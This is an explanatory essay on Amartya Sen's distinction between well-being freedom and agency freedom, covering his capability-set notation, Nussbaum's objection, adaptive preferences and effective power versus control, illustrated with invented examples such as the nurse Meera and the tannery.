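# Agency Freedom and Well-being Freedom: Sen's Distinction and Its Use in Measuring Human Influence

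## What do "well-being freedom" and "agency freedom" mean?

Amartya Sen, the Indian economist and philosopher who won the 1998 Nobel Prize in economics, distinguishes well-being freedom from agency freedom. Well-being freedom is the freedom to have a good life oneself, which includes being healthy, eating enough, and seeing friends. Agency freedom is the freedom to bring about the goals one values and has reason to value, some of which may not improve one's own life. A woman who wants to save a distant forest and can do so has agency freedom in that matter, even if she never visits the forest.

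Both terms belong to the capability approach, which Sen introduced in a 1979 lecture. People who use the approach judge how well a person is doing by what that person is able to do and be. It began with questions about equality and poverty, and Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, finds that it is now used in public health, education and the design of technology.

*Freedom of Choice* (Sen, 1987) works mainly with a "positive" view of freedom, meaning what a person can actually choose to do or achieve. On the "negative" view, freedom is the absence of interference by other people or the state. A man who goes hungry because wages are low, though nobody has stopped him from looking for better work, is short of freedom on the positive view but may have lost none on the negative view. Sen still gives interference special weight, since one person's deliberate violation of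 another's freedom seems bad in its own right.

### What Sen was rejecting

*Functionings and Capabilities* (Basu and López-Calva, 2002) describes traditional welfare economics as identifying a person's well-being with command over goods and services, which in practice means income. Economists often also treat income as a route to "utility", roughly satisfaction. Sen thought income and utility were both the wrong things to measure.

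In *The Standard of Living* (1985), Sen uses an example to show that a higher income does not always bring a higher standard of living. A and B are both poor, but A earns more and eats more than B. A also has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease, and ends up worse nourished than B. Sen thinks it obvious that A does not have the higher standard of living. He also notes that in 1984 South Africa had a national product of $2,340 per head and a life expectancy at birth of 54 years, while Sri Lanka had $360 and 70 years. Robeyns reports that in a Chilean household survey analysed by Caterina Ruggeri Laderchi in 1997, income by itself was not a significant predictor of who fell short in health, schooling or child nutrition.

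Adam Smith noted that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but a day-labourer in the Europe of his time would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. The same achievement, appearing in public without shame, therefore cost more in Smith's Europe. Similarly, a person in a rich society may need a higher income than a person in a poor one to do the same things.

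Sen also rejects satisfaction as a measure of well-being, on any of the three usual readings of "utility". If utility is pleasure, then someone who is poor, overworked and ill, but whom religion or propaganda has taught to be content, counts as doing well. If utility is the fulfilment of desires, then people who have given up hoping for much count as doing well once they get the little they still want. (Wants that have shrunk in this way are called adaptive preferences.) If utility is whatever a person chooses, then a sacrifice for a football team or a great-aunt counts as a benefit to the person who made it. Sen does not deny that happiness is valuable, but objects to treating it as the only thing that is.

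The philosopher John Rawls had gone beyond income with a list of "primary goods" that includes basic liberties, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Sen found this more promising than income alone, but objected that people differ in what they can do with the same primary goods, just as they do with the same income.

### Functionings and the capability set

Sen's alternative begins with functionings, which are things a person is or does, such as being well fed or taking part in village life. Sen (1988), in *The Concept of Development*, calls them "doings" and "beings". Keiding (2018), in *Capabilities and Nontrivial Indices of Health-Related Quality of Life*, uses a car to distinguish functionings from goods, characteristics and utility. The car is a good, transport is a characteristic of that good, moving around in the car is a functioning, and the pleasure of driving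 it is utility. An owner who cannot drive has the car and its characteristic but does not move around in it, because the functioning belongs to a person rather than to the car.

A person's functionings describe how they are living, such as how well nourished, mobile and educated they are. Their capability set contains every combination of functionings open to them, rather than each functioning they could achieve separately. For example, if a mother can either work full time or look after her baby herself, but cannot do both, no combination in her capability set includes both.

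The meaning of "capability" varies. Crooked Timber's *Functionings and capabilities* (2014) points out that in Sen's earliest work each person has one "capability", which is the entire set. Later writers tend to use the plural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), for instance, uses "capabilities" for the individual doings and beings that people can achieve if they choose.

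The capability set matters because how a person lives may not show what other lives were open to them. If two people have eaten nothing for three days, one because she is fasting and the other because she has no food, their bodies may be in exactly the same state. They then get the same entry for the elementary functioning of nourishment, but only the fasting person's capability set includes a life with ordinary meals.

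Sen gives two ways to represent this difference. The first is to leave the functionings unchanged and evaluate a person's situation by both the life they lead and the set of lives from which they chose it. The second is to build the choice into the functioning, so that going without food when one could have eaten is a different functioning from simply going without food. Sen calls such functionings "refined". The ordinary word "fasting" already describes a refined functioning, because a person who eats nothing is fasting only if they could eat.

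Standard consumer theory does not count that loss. A shopper's budget set contains every bundle of goods the shopper can afford, but economists value the set only by the bundle the shopper picks. If all the other bundles were taken away, the shopper would, according to the theory, be exactly as well off as before. Similarly, Keiding points out that ranking capability sets only by the best life in each adds nothing to ordinary utility analysis.

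### The notation of *Commodities and Capabilities*

Sen put these ideas into symbols in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). Basu and López-Calva give the notation in full. For any one person:

- x is the list of goods the person has.
- c(x) is the list of characteristics of those goods. The function c is the same for everybody.
- f is a way of using the goods, which turns characteristics into functionings. The person picks f from F, the set of all the ways of using goods that are open to them.
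- b = f(c(x)) is the list of functionings that results.

If the goods are fixed, the functionings within reach are

P(x) = { b : b = f(c(x)) for some f in F }.

Usually, though, people have some say over which goods they have. Let X be the set of all the bundles of goods the person could command, which Sen calls their entitlements. Then the capability set is

Q = { b : b = f(c(x)) for some f in F and some x in X }.

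Q is everything the person could be or do, given the goods they could get and the ways they could use them.

The standard example in this literature is a bicycle. Suppose Anna and Ben each have just enough money for either a bicycle or a bus pass, so X is the same for both. Anna is fit, but Ben has a bad hip, walks slowly and cannot pedal. For simplicity, let b have only two entries, the kilometres a person can cover in an hour and the kilograms they can carry while doing so. Their options might look like this, with made-up numbers and only the best uses of each good listed.

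| Good | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | (15, 0) riding light; (10, 20) riding with full bags | (2, 10) wheeling it along with bags on the handlebars |
| Bus pass | (20, 5) riding the bus | (2, 0) walking, because he cannot climb the bus's steps |

Each cell of the table is a P(x). Anna's capability set Q contains the three pairs in her column, and Ben's contains the two in his. They have the same money and the same access to goods, and differ only in F. If the bus company buys low-floor buses, Ben's bus pass gives him (20, 5), the same as Anna's, and his capability set grows considerably even though his income hasn't changed. His satisfaction may not have been a good guide to his capabilities at any stage. In Sen's version of the example, the disabled owner of the bicycle may have come to terms with his condition and take pleasure in small mercies, but he still cannot get about.

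We have not yet established how much any of these options is worth. The pair (10, 20) is better than (2, 10) for both speed and carrying power, so anyone who values the two at all must rank it higher. Sen calls this reasoning "dominance". It cannot rank (10, 20) against (20, 5), because one option is better for carrying and the other for speed. Ranking them requires weights, and choosing the weights is a value judgement that the notation does not settle. Where people cannot agree on exact weights, Sen advises using a range of plausible ones and accepting that some pairs will stay unranked.

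### Two distinctions and four cells

People also want things beyond their own lives, such as for their children, their country or their football team, and Sen's term "agency" covers these too. A person's agency goals are all the goals they have reason to value, normally including their own well-being. Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, gives as examples being well nourished, owning a sports car, protecting the environment and the demise of one's enemies. The goals must be the person's own, so someone who merely carries out another's aims is not pursuing agency goals.

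Sen distinguishes well-being from the rest of agency using two of his earlier terms, sympathy and commitment. If another person's misery makes me miserable and I feel better for relieving it, that is sympathy, and helping raises my own well-being. If I help although, on balance, I gain nothing by it, that is commitment, which counts towards agency but not well-being. In the extreme case, someone who gives their life for a cause and wins has a great agency achievement with no matching achievement of well-being.

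The second distinction, illustrated by the difference between fasting and starving, is between what a person achieves and what they are free to achieve. Combining it with the first distinction gives four questions to ask about anyone. The examples in the table all come from the life of Meera, an imaginary nurse in a river town. She wants the authorities to close a tannery that pollutes the water downstream. She lives upstream of the tannery, and her commitment to the cause brings her no net benefit.

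| | Well-being | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Achievement** | **Well-being achievement:** how well a person's own life is going. *Meera is healthy, eats well and enjoys her work.* | **Agency achievement:** a person's success in all the goals they have reason to value, whether or not these concern their own life. *The tannery closes, as Meera wanted. Her health and her work, which she also values, count here too.* |
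| **Freedom** | **Well-being freedom:** the freedom to achieve well-being, represented by the capability set. *Meera could also live well in other ways, by taking a hospital post in the city or by working half-time and seeing more of her friends.* | **Agency freedom:** the freedom to bring about the goals one values and has reason to value. *The town has a working process for complaints, through which Meera can get the tannery closed if she decides to pursue it.* |

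Meera's own health appears in both columns, because it is part of how her life is going and is also one of her goals, so the columns don't separate self-interest from altruism. The tannery appears only in the agency column.

The formal apparatus covers less ground than the table. The set Q contains functionings, and functionings are things that Meera is or does. Taking part in a campaign is a functioning, so the freedom to campaign belongs in Q. The closing of the tannery is something that happens to a tannery. It has no entry in b, and someone who knew Meera's capability set down to the last detail might still not know whether she could bring it about. (Whether she must do so with her own hands, or whether it is enough that officials act on her wishes, is a separate question about agency freedom.)

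### Where Sen set the distinction out

The main source is Sen's three Dewey Lectures of 1984, published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in April 1985 as *Well-being, Agency and Freedom*. The first lecture is mostly about what information moral judgements should draw on, the second about well-being, and the third about agency. In the paper's abstract, Sen describes well-being and agency as two perspectives on persons, "neither of which can subsume the other". Martha Nussbaum, the other pioneer of the capability approach, rejects the distinction.

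*Commodities and Capabilities* came out in the same year as the printed lectures. It is very short, and Oxford reissued it after Sen's Nobel Prize, according to Understanding Society's *Sen on well-being* (2011). Sen returned to the distinction in *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), which has a chapter called "Freedom, Agency and Well-Being". Keleher takes most of the definitions of agency from that book. Sen's 1993 essay *Capability and Well-Being* combines the two distinctions in a fourfold grid, according to Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development*.

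*Development as Freedom* (1999) is Sen's best-known statement for general readers, and in it he gives two reasons for putting freedom at the centre of economic development. The evaluative reason is that we should judge progress by whether people have become freer. The effectiveness reason is that development depends on what people do as free agents. Sen adds, in a passage that Keleher quotes, that the social, political and economic opportunities open to people limit this freedom of agency.

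## Why keep agency and well-being apart?

In the Dewey Lectures, Sen keeps agency and well-being apart because people hold goals that are not about themselves, and gaining the power to pursue such a goal can leave a person worse off. He rejects two arguments for merging the two columns of his four-cell table, either of which someone could make while accepting all its definitions. The first is that if Meera wants the tannery closed, closing it may be part of a good life for her, so well-being covers it. The second is that agency covers everything, since her own health is among her goals.

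### Goals beyond one's own life

In *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, Sabina Alkire (2008) describes a person who volunteers late into the evening at a homeless shelter. The work may advance the volunteer's goals but lower their well-being by leaving them tired and anxious. Sen uses the term "open conditionality" because agency can serve any type of aim, whereas well-being concerns only the person's own life.

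The volunteer may also gain company and a sense of purpose, which makes the example less clear-cut. Robeyns remarks that very few doctoral students would say that writing a dissertation makes them happy, yet it can give their lives meaning, and she is willing to count such meaning as a functioning in an account of well-being. If we count the volunteer's sense of purpose in the same way, the volunteer may be better off overall. Sen partly agrees. In a passage that Alkire quotes, he says that for "an integrated person" it is likely, and possibly inevitable, that acting as an agent will influence well-being.

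Agency and well-being can influence each other, but they are not the same. Suppose a woman campaigns for years against a tannery, then moves abroad and never hears that it has closed. She has achieved what she worked for, but the closure has not changed her health, friendships or mood.

Some philosophers would say that the campaigner's life went better all the same. On the simplest desire-fulfilment theory, a person's well-being is the extent to which their desires come true, whether or not they know it. Anyone who holds that theory has little use for Sen's distinction. Sen rejects the theory because of adaptive preferences, but it is also possible to keep part of it. Robeyns thinks that capability theorists often use a desire-fulfilment account restricted to desires about functionings. The closing of a tannery is not a functioning, so on this account it adds nothing to the campaigner's well-being,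 and Sen's distinction still holds.

The philosopher David Crocker, quoted by Keleher, pictures the result as three nested circles. The largest circle holds everything a person chooses, for whatever reason. The middle circle holds the choices that affect the person's own well-being, and the smallest holds those that affect parts of their standard of living, such as nutrition and health. Keleher places pleasure at news of peace in a distant country in the middle circle, because it adds to a person's well-being by making them happier but does not change their personal circumstances.

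Sen also discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim can either watch a bandit kill twenty people or kill one of them himself and save the rest. Everyone else, Sen says, has a straightforward reason to rejoice if Jim goes ahead, but Jim has to take seriously that he will have killed someone. If we recorded only well-being, Jim's part in the death would appear only as whatever distress it caused him. As an agent, he is responsible for it even if he feels no distress. Alkire sets the case aside because she thinks it concerns how to assess a state of affairs rather than agency itself. That seems right, since the case gives us a reason to see people as agents but doesn't show how much agency anyone has.

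### A conflict in numbers

This example returns to Meera, the imaginary nurse, at a time when the town has no process for complaints. We score each year of her life out of 10 for her own well-being, and score the tannery 0 if it stays open and 10 if it closes. We assume she cares only about these two things, and equally, so her success in her goals is the average of the two scores.

| Option | Meera's well-being | The tannery | Success in her goals |
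|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary year | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| A year of hearings | 6 | 10 | 8 |

At this stage Meera can only have the ordinary year. Then the town sets up a complaints process, which makes the year of hearings possible. Meera chooses by her goals, so she goes to the hearings. The most she can achieve of what she values doubles from 4 to 8, but her well-being falls from 8 to 6.

Meera need not be a saint for this to happen. If she gives her own well-being a weight of w and the tannery a weight of 1 − w, she prefers the hearings whenever

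6w + 10(1 − w) > 8w,

which simplifies to w < 5/6. Even if she cares four times as much about her own life as about the tannery (w = 0.8), she will choose the hearings and be worse off for it.

Only her well-being achievement has fallen. She can still choose the ordinary year, so her well-being freedom is at least as great as before, and someone who looked only at her capability set would see nothing wrong.

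Suppose the other numbers stay the same, but once Meera can attend a hearing, the thought of it spoils her evenings with friends, and the ordinary year drops from 8 to 7. Every year now open to her is worse for her well-being than the one she had before. If we judge her well-being freedom by the best life within her reach, it has shrunk, even though the town only added an option. Meera can no longer do nothing with a clear conscience because, as with fasting, having the option changes what it means to go without it.

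Sen discusses a milder problem of this kind in *Inequality Reexamined*, and Keleher illustrates it with the example of sending letters. She is glad that she can send them over great distances, but she would be no better off if she also had to decide whether each one went by truck or by van, and at noon or at ten in the morning. In Sen's view, someone who counts such trivial choices as extra freedom has overlooked the loss of a more important option, that of "leading a peaceful and unbothered life". This reasoning doesn't apply to Meera, because she cares a great deal about her new option. She really has gained freedom, even though it has left her worse off.

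In his 1987 lecture, Sen separates the questions of how much freedom a person has, how much that freedom matters to the person's well-being, and how it bears on what is good for society or right to do. Meera has more freedom than before but is worse off, and the town may still have been right to set up the process.

Could we manage with only one of the two scores? Compare Meera with Anil, a neighbour who cares about nothing except his own life and has a well-being of 8. His success in his goals is therefore also 8. Before the complaints process, Meera and Anil had the same well-being, but Meera had only 4 for her goals. Afterwards they have the same success in their goals, but Meera's well-being is only 6. So nobody could work out either score from the other. (Comparing the goal scores of two people is a rough business, because each score depends on what that person happens to want. Adaptive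 preferences make this much worse, as we will see.)

A person's agency goals normally include their own well-being, but only at the weight they give it. A mother who gives almost no weight to her own meals, as long as her children eat, can largely achieve her goals while going hungry. We need a separate measure of well-being that counts her hunger fully, whatever she thinks of it.

### Nussbaum's objection

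Martha Nussbaum agrees that agency matters. She describes people as sources of agency, with their own plans to make and lives to live. But she rejects using a separate distinction between agency and well-being, for two reasons that Keleher sets out.

One objection, from Nussbaum, concerns the word "well-being". Utilitarians often use it for a passive state of satisfaction, whereas Sen uses it for active doings and beings. Nussbaum fears that readers who see "well-being" set against "agency" will assume that all the activity belongs to agency. Keleher accepts that some readers may be confused at first, but replies that philosophy and economics are full of technical terms that need repeated explanation, such as Aristotle's *eudaimonia* and Mill's "utility". I think this reply is sufficient, because the distinction is worth explaining if it is useful.

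Nussbaum's other, more serious reason is that she thinks the distinction between capability and functioning already captures everything important. A person who has the capability to do something is free to choose and achieve it, and so is free to act as an agent in that matter. This makes agency freedom an aspect of capability. On Keleher's reading, agency achievements are then the functionings that a person autonomously chooses and freely achieves. Going without food is an agency achievement for the fasting person, who could have eaten, but not for the starving person.

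This works well for fasting, but fasting only involves deciding for oneself about one's own body, and "agency" also covers pursuing goals beyond one's own life. To deal with Meera, Nussbaum would have to count "closing the tannery" as one of her functionings. Keleher accepts this, since she allows a functioning to be a change in the world. Crocker does not, because he holds that all functionings are strictly well-being achievements, although Keleher adds that Sen does not share this view. So much of the dispute depends on how widely we use the word "functioning". Nussbaum's single distinction can cover everything in Sen's table if the word is used widely, but not if functionings are only what a person is or does, as in the notation of *Commodities and Capabilities*.

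Even on the wide use of "capability", we would have to identify which of Meera's capabilities make her own life better. Otherwise her year of hearings would look like pure gain. Keleher concedes that people who follow Nussbaum may have to stress that only some capabilities improve the life of the person who has them. Doing so would restate Sen's distinction in different terms.

In their chapter *Capability and Agency*, Crocker and Robeyns defend the distinction by arguing that it makes room for a conception of freedom and responsibility that breaks with egoism. People do not simply maximise their own narrow interests, and a theory should not describe them that way. This is a good reply to economists who assume self-interest, but it is less effective against Nussbaum, who does not. Her list of central human capabilities includes "affiliation", and Keleher points out that a person capable of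 affiliation can want other people's lives to go well and work with them towards shared goals.

Crocker's 2008 book gives a deeper explanation of the disagreement. Sen leaves it to communities to decide, through democratic deliberation, which capabilities to value and how to weigh them. Nussbaum proposes a philosophical account of human flourishing for nations to write into their constitutions, and lets people decide how to specify and implement it. Crocker thinks this leaves them much less to decide than Sen's approach does, and that the structure of Nussbaum's theory requires her to reject Sen's distinction.

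Keleher replies that Crocker underrates how open Nussbaum's list of capabilities is. Nussbaum calls it "open-ended and humble", has revised it after years of discussion across cultures, and expects countries to vary it. She does not require anyone to use the capabilities on it. Sen has said he does not object to lists of capabilities as long as nobody fixes them forever.

Keleher is persuasive about the list, though a constitutional guarantee is meant to limit what a majority can decide later. But this part of the argument is about who should choose the capabilities that matter. Whether a philosopher or a community chooses them, they still need to distinguish Meera's health from her campaign, and choosing democratically doesn't ensure that a community will do so.

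Keleher concludes that Sen and Nussbaum agree on fundamentals and differ mostly in style and emphasis. I think she is right about their aims, since both want to expand what people can do while treating them as agents. But the difference in how they count agency and well-being still matters to anyone who has to measure the results, because someone who records only that Meera's capabilities have grown will miss what she lost as a result.

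Robeyns takes a more permissive view than any of them. She divides the capability approach into modules. Some have fixed content that every capability theory must accept, while others must be included but can be filled in different ways. Agency is of the second kind, though it can be left out for a good reason, as when a researcher only wants to know how closely income correlates with certain functionings. Theorists can give agency a central or a small role, or specify what it depends on. Tom De Herdt, for instance, studied a food relief programme in Kinshasa and treated freedom from public shame as a precondition of agency.

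Nussbaum passes this test because her list includes practical reason, the ability to form a conception of the good life and plan one's own, which Robeyns accepts as one account of agency. But the test is easier than Sen's, because a theorist can pass it by explaining how people make choices about their own lives, without asking whether they can achieve anything beyond those lives.

### Who decides what people have "reason to value"?

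Meera's goal is easy to approve of, but many people's goals are not. In a passage that Alkire quotes from the Dewey Lectures, Sen denies that everything that appeals to a person must count towards their agency freedom. Somebody therefore has to assess the person's aims, and Sen says this assessment "may be important and exacting".

The person concerned could decide what she has reason to value. Keleher leans towards this view when she counts all of a person's considered goals, "whatever they may be". But this would include cruel goals, provided that the person has thought about them. The community could decide instead, through public deliberation. But if a town thinks that girls should not study, it may decide that a girl who wants to study has no reason to value studying. A philosopher's list could protect her, but Crocker's complaint about Nussbaum would then apply again.

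Alkire takes the stricter reading, on which an aim must survive some assessment before it counts towards agency. She also reports a serious objection from several critics that if evil goals do not count as agency, the concept is no use for analysing oppression, cruelty or theft. She notes, too, that the strict reading fits badly with some of Sen's own illustrations of responsible agency, such as Lady Macbeth and Othello.

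The tannery's owner, who wants to keep polluting the river, illustrates the difficulty. Suppose he has no reason to value this goal. On the strict reading, he has no agency freedom in the matter, so the complaints process takes none away. But he has plainly lost a power he had over the river, and it is hard to understand why he hired a lawyer if our description of the town omits that loss.

Robeyns has a better way of handling such cases, though she presents it for functionings and capabilities rather than for agency. She thinks we should define these terms neutrally and judge their value afterwards. In an example she takes from Nussbaum, some men have the capability to rape because their country allows rape within marriage or its courts never punish rapists. This capability is real but terrible, and no country should protect it. Robeyns argues that theorists who build "reason to value" into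 the definition merge the decision about what kind of thing to look at with the decision about which things of that kind are good, though each needs its own justification.

If we treat agency the same way, we first record that the owner had the power to keep the tannery open and that Meera now has the power to close it. We then say separately which power we would rather people had, and why, so that a reader who disagrees with our judgement can still use the record.

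The judgement can be difficult even when nobody is cruel. Robeyns discusses caring for relatives, which many people find rewarding, but which others (usually women) do because their families expect it or because nobody else will. Caring may also be good for someone at a few hours a week but bad at sixty. She suggests describing the valuable capability more exactly, as being able to provide care while having a real option not to, where declining would not leave the relative without care. An interviewer who knew the family could probably find out whether a daughter had that option, but this is usually not possible in a large survey.

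The "reason to value" test is also strange to apply to some people. Alkire mentions very young children, who may defiantly not value going to school, and people with severe impairments of reasoning. Sen's account assumes rational agents, so anyone who wants to include these groups in a measure of agency has to extend it.

### Adaptive preferences

Sen argued against measuring well-being by satisfaction because people who are badly off learn to want little. Tania Burchardt found in British data that people soon get used to a rise in income but adapt much less to a fall. Robeyns reports that in 2006 Burchardt drew an awkward conclusion from this kind of adaptation. A government that cared only about satisfaction should prefer people to keep their places in the income distribution, since the losers from any reshuffle would lose more satisfaction than the winners gained.

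In *Agency goals, adaptation and capability sets* (2009), Burchardt turns the argument against Sen's own approach. She argues that it applies equally to measures of success in agency goals, because people's goals are as likely to adapt as their feelings. Her evidence comes from the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born in Britain that year. According to Robeyns's summary, the young people's aspirations depended on their socio-economic background and experience. Among sixteen-year-olds who had the capability to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to do so.

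Leila and Josie are two imaginary sixteen-year-olds. Leila wants to become an engineer and ends up as a technician. Josie, whose family has always assumed that school is for other people, wants to leave and work in a shop, and does. If we measure agency by success in one's goals, Josie scores higher than Leila, and a minister could raise the national average by discouraging ambition.

Switching from agency achievement to agency freedom doesn't help much, because Josie is entirely free to bring about the goals she values. Well-being freedom looks more promising, because staying on at school is in her capability set whether or not she wants to do it. A researcher who lists her options will at least record it, but then has to interpret her decision to leave. Capability theorists normally respect an adult's choice not to use a capability as a matter of personal agency. But if the choice comes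 from years of low expectations, they may be mistaking an effect of deprivation for agency.

Robeyns also identifies an earlier problem, in the choice of which capabilities to measure. Many researchers make this choice by consulting the people concerned. A group that has learned to think of something as out of reach may leave it off the list, and then nobody will measure whether they have it. So adaptation affects both sides of Sen's distinction. It changes the goals by which we would judge a person's agency, and it can change both the list of capabilities and the choices people make from their capability sets.

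Theorists disagree about what counts as an adaptive preference. The social theorist Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox does this unconsciously, to escape the pain of wanting what he can't have. Elster defines adaptive preferences only by this process, not by what would be good for the fox. His definition seems to exclude Josie, who never wanted to stay at school and so had no such pain to escape.

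The philosopher Serene Khader calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and we think they would not have formed it in better ones. This definition includes people who never had the larger desire. Whether it includes Josie depends on whether basic flourishing requires more than ten or eleven years of school, and reasonable people will disagree about that. For Nussbaum, people have adaptive preferences when they do not want the capabilities on her list because injustice, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed what they want.

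Khader and Nussbaum can therefore say what is wrong with a preference, but only by using a standard from outside it. This again raises the problem of who decides what people have reason to value. If we take people's goals as they state them, we risk measuring what they have resigned themselves to, but correcting those goals replaces their judgement with ours, and we may then describe the result as their agency.

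This problem has no general solution, but some approaches are better than others. Khader warns that outsiders tend to mistake a real obstacle for a psychological one, overlook a sensible trade-off between goods, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. A woman who doesn't look for paid work may be timid, or she may know that nobody within ten miles will hire her. David Clark, writing about development studies, found only limited support for the adaptation argument in the available evidence, which he thought was hard to interpret.

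In small projects, Khader recommends that a practitioner who suspects adaptation work with the people concerned, first to find out how the preference affects their lives and then to look for a strategy for change. Ina Conradie worked in this deliberative way with women in a South African township. Researchers with large datasets can't do that, but they can check whether aspirations differ systematically by class, caste or gender, as Burchardt did, and treat a large difference as a warning. Robeyns cautions that even when they find adaptation, they will not always be able to remove it from the data.

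Adaptation can also work in reverse, with satisfaction falling as agency grows, and a single score is just as confusing in this case. Alkire begins her paper with Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in the United States and campaigned against it. Douglass wrote that after he learned to read, freedom was "ever present to torment me with a sense of my wretched condition". His satisfaction fell, and presumably so did his success in achieving his goals, since he now had an enormous goal that he could not yet reach. But learning to read was one of the things that made him a more powerful agent, and he later won his freedom and worked for the freedom of others.

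### What survives

Keleher reports Sen's answer to Nussbaum from a 2008 paper. Sen agrees that both well-being freedom and agency freedom can count as capabilities. He still wants to recognise both types, because well-being freedom may be of more general interest to public policy, while agency freedom is of primary interest to a person's own sense of values.

Other people's duties towards us depend more on how our lives are going than on how much we want something. If Anil's brother would rather have the town repair his football club's stand than treat his asthma, his preference does not oblige the town to repair the stand, though the town may well owe him the treatment.

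But Sen's division of labour is too neat. Meera's complaints process is a public institution, as are courts, elections and a free press, and people use all of them for goals that have nothing to do with their own well-being. The town cannot promise both Meera and the tannery's owner that they will win. It can give both of them a fair way to pursue what they want, and whether it has done so is as much a question for public policy as the state of the clinic.

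Keeping separate accounts is therefore justified, whether we call them agency and well-being or two kinds of capability. Success in one's goals is much harder to defend as a measure of agency. Josie scores too high on it, and Douglass scores too low for the years when he could read but was not yet free. To assess the agency of either, we would need to know what they wanted, what they could have brought about if they had wanted it, and what they ever had the chance to want.

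## Can people have agency freedom without being in control?

Sen thinks people can be free to pursue their goals even when somebody else makes the decisions and does the work, as long as the outcome is what they would have chosen and happens because they would have chosen it. Meera doesn't have to close the tannery herself, or even attend a hearing. If the town's inspectors close it because she and her neighbours want it closed, then on Sen's account the neighbours have "effective power" over the tannery, which he also calls effective freedom.

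Sen contrasts effective power with control, which means making the choice and carrying out the procedure oneself. In the definition Alkire takes from the Dewey Lectures, a person can have control whether or not they get the result they want. For example, a man who conducts his own defence in court has control over it even if he loses. He would have much less control if he left everything to a good lawyer, but a better chance of winning.

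### The unconscious patient

In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2009) describes an accident victim who is unconscious and cannot choose his own treatment. The doctor knows which treatment the patient would have preferred and chooses it for that reason. Sen holds that the doctor has affirmed the patient's freedom, not violated it.

The doctor might also have chosen the treatment because it was best for the patient's health, and often both reasons lead to the same treatment. To separate them, Sen supposes that the patient is well known to reject medicines that come from cruel experiments on animals, and that the doctor thinks one of these medicines would do him the most good. Withholding it would respect the patient's freedom but do less for his well-being, and giving it would do the opposite. Agency and well-being therefore conflict even though the patient does nothing.

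Sen extends the idea to public health. If the authorities eliminate an epidemic because the residents want it gone, the residents have effective power, though none of them controls the decision. If the authorities do it because they think it will improve the residents' welfare, their reason is worthy but different. In the Dewey Lectures, Sen says that effective power in such cases may have to be judged by what all or nearly all members of the group would have chosen. This is sensible for epidemics, which can't be eliminated for one person alone, but it means that the group can have a power that some of its members lack. For example, a resident who objects to the spraying of her street has no effective power over it, even if the authorities are doing what her neighbours want.

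The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick tied liberty much more closely to control. In his view, a right to liberty lets a person decide certain matters for themselves, without guaranteeing the outcome. Sen replies with the example of a non-smoker who does not want smoke blown in her face. She can have full control over her own actions and still breathe someone else's smoke. A legislature could ban smoking when others object, whenever others are present, or in public places altogether. To know which ban is strict enough, legislators have to ask whether the non-smoker still ends up breathing smoke. So even if, as a defender of Nozick can say, each law only restricts what smokers may do, legislators have to consider the outcome as well as the permitted actions.

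Effective power carries its own danger because other people must judge what someone would have chosen. Sen allows the doctor to aim at what the patient would choose "given enough knowledge and understanding", but almost anyone who overrides a patient can claim that the patient would agree if he understood. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, suggests that what someone would have chosen matters to their freedom only if it expresses a disposition they have now. The patient's objection to animal experiments meets this condition, but the doctor's theory that a week in a laboratory would end that objection does not. Sen adds that an adequate opportunity to reason about what one wants is itself part of freedom, which is important where people's preferences have adapted to deprivation.

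### Taking part, having power and being lucky

In *Inequality Reexamined*, Sen also distinguishes two kinds of success. "Realized agency success" means that a person's goal comes true, whatever part they played. "Instrumental agency success" means that it comes true and they played some part in bringing it about. Keleher puts these together with control and effective power, using the example of someone who wants peace in another country:

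- She has control if she negotiates the ceasefire herself and makes sure that it happens.
- She has instrumental agency success if she helps to bring peace about, for instance by starting a campaign and lobbying politicians.
- She has effective power if her representatives negotiate peace because they know that she and others like her want it. She need not have told them, and they may have learned it from opinion polls in which she took no part.
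- She has realized agency success if peace comes at all, even if it has nothing to do with her.

Keleher ranks these forms of empowerment from most to least robust, but the order does not always hold. A campaigner may make a real contribution to a peace that would have come without her, so the outcome did not depend on what she wanted. A citizen who does nothing may have more power over the result if the government is anxious to please people like her.

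In Keleher's other example, Alex wants a chocolate cake and Bailey bakes one. If Bailey does so because Alex wants it, Alex has effective power. But Bailey may have meant to bake something else and picked up the wrong cake mix, or may have baked the cake to please a third person, or even to ruin a diet that Bailey thinks Alex is on. Alex's goal is achieved in all these cases, so Alex has realized agency success.

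Keleher argues that Sen is wrong to count such cases as achievements of Alex's agency. Alex's goal came true through Bailey's agency, and the cake does not reflect any power of Alex's. If Alex enjoys the cake, we can record that separately as a gain in well-being.

This is a serious objection because Sen defines agency achievement as success in all one's goals. Meera's year of hearings gave her a score of 8 for success in her goals. Suppose instead that the town never sets up its complaints process, and the tannery closes because its owner goes bankrupt. Meera has an ordinary year with a well-being of 8, and the tannery still scores 10, so her success in her goals, which is the average of the two, rises to 9. Her score is therefore highest in the version where she has no power over the tannery.

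There is still some reason to record Meera's success. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen distinguished two values in the successful exercise of freedom: that the world conforms to my will, and that I make it conform. He added that the second sometimes doesn't matter much. Meera has good reason to be pleased about the bankruptcy, and a description of her life that left it out would be incomplete. But Keleher is right that it is no evidence of her agency, and a measure of people's power should not go up because they are lucky.

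Effective power also requires the other person to get the preference right. If Bailey wrongly believes that Alex would choose tiramisu and makes it, Alex may enjoy it more than the cake. Keleher says this would improve Alex's well-being but not Alex's agency.

She is more generous when Bailey tries to bake the chocolate cake for Alex but burns it. She thinks the attempt still seems to enhance Alex's agency, though she is not sure Sen would agree. One burnt cake does not prove that Alex has no effective power, just as one lost case does not prove that a client's lawyer is useless. But if Bailey burned every cake, it would be odd to say that Alex had the power to get one.

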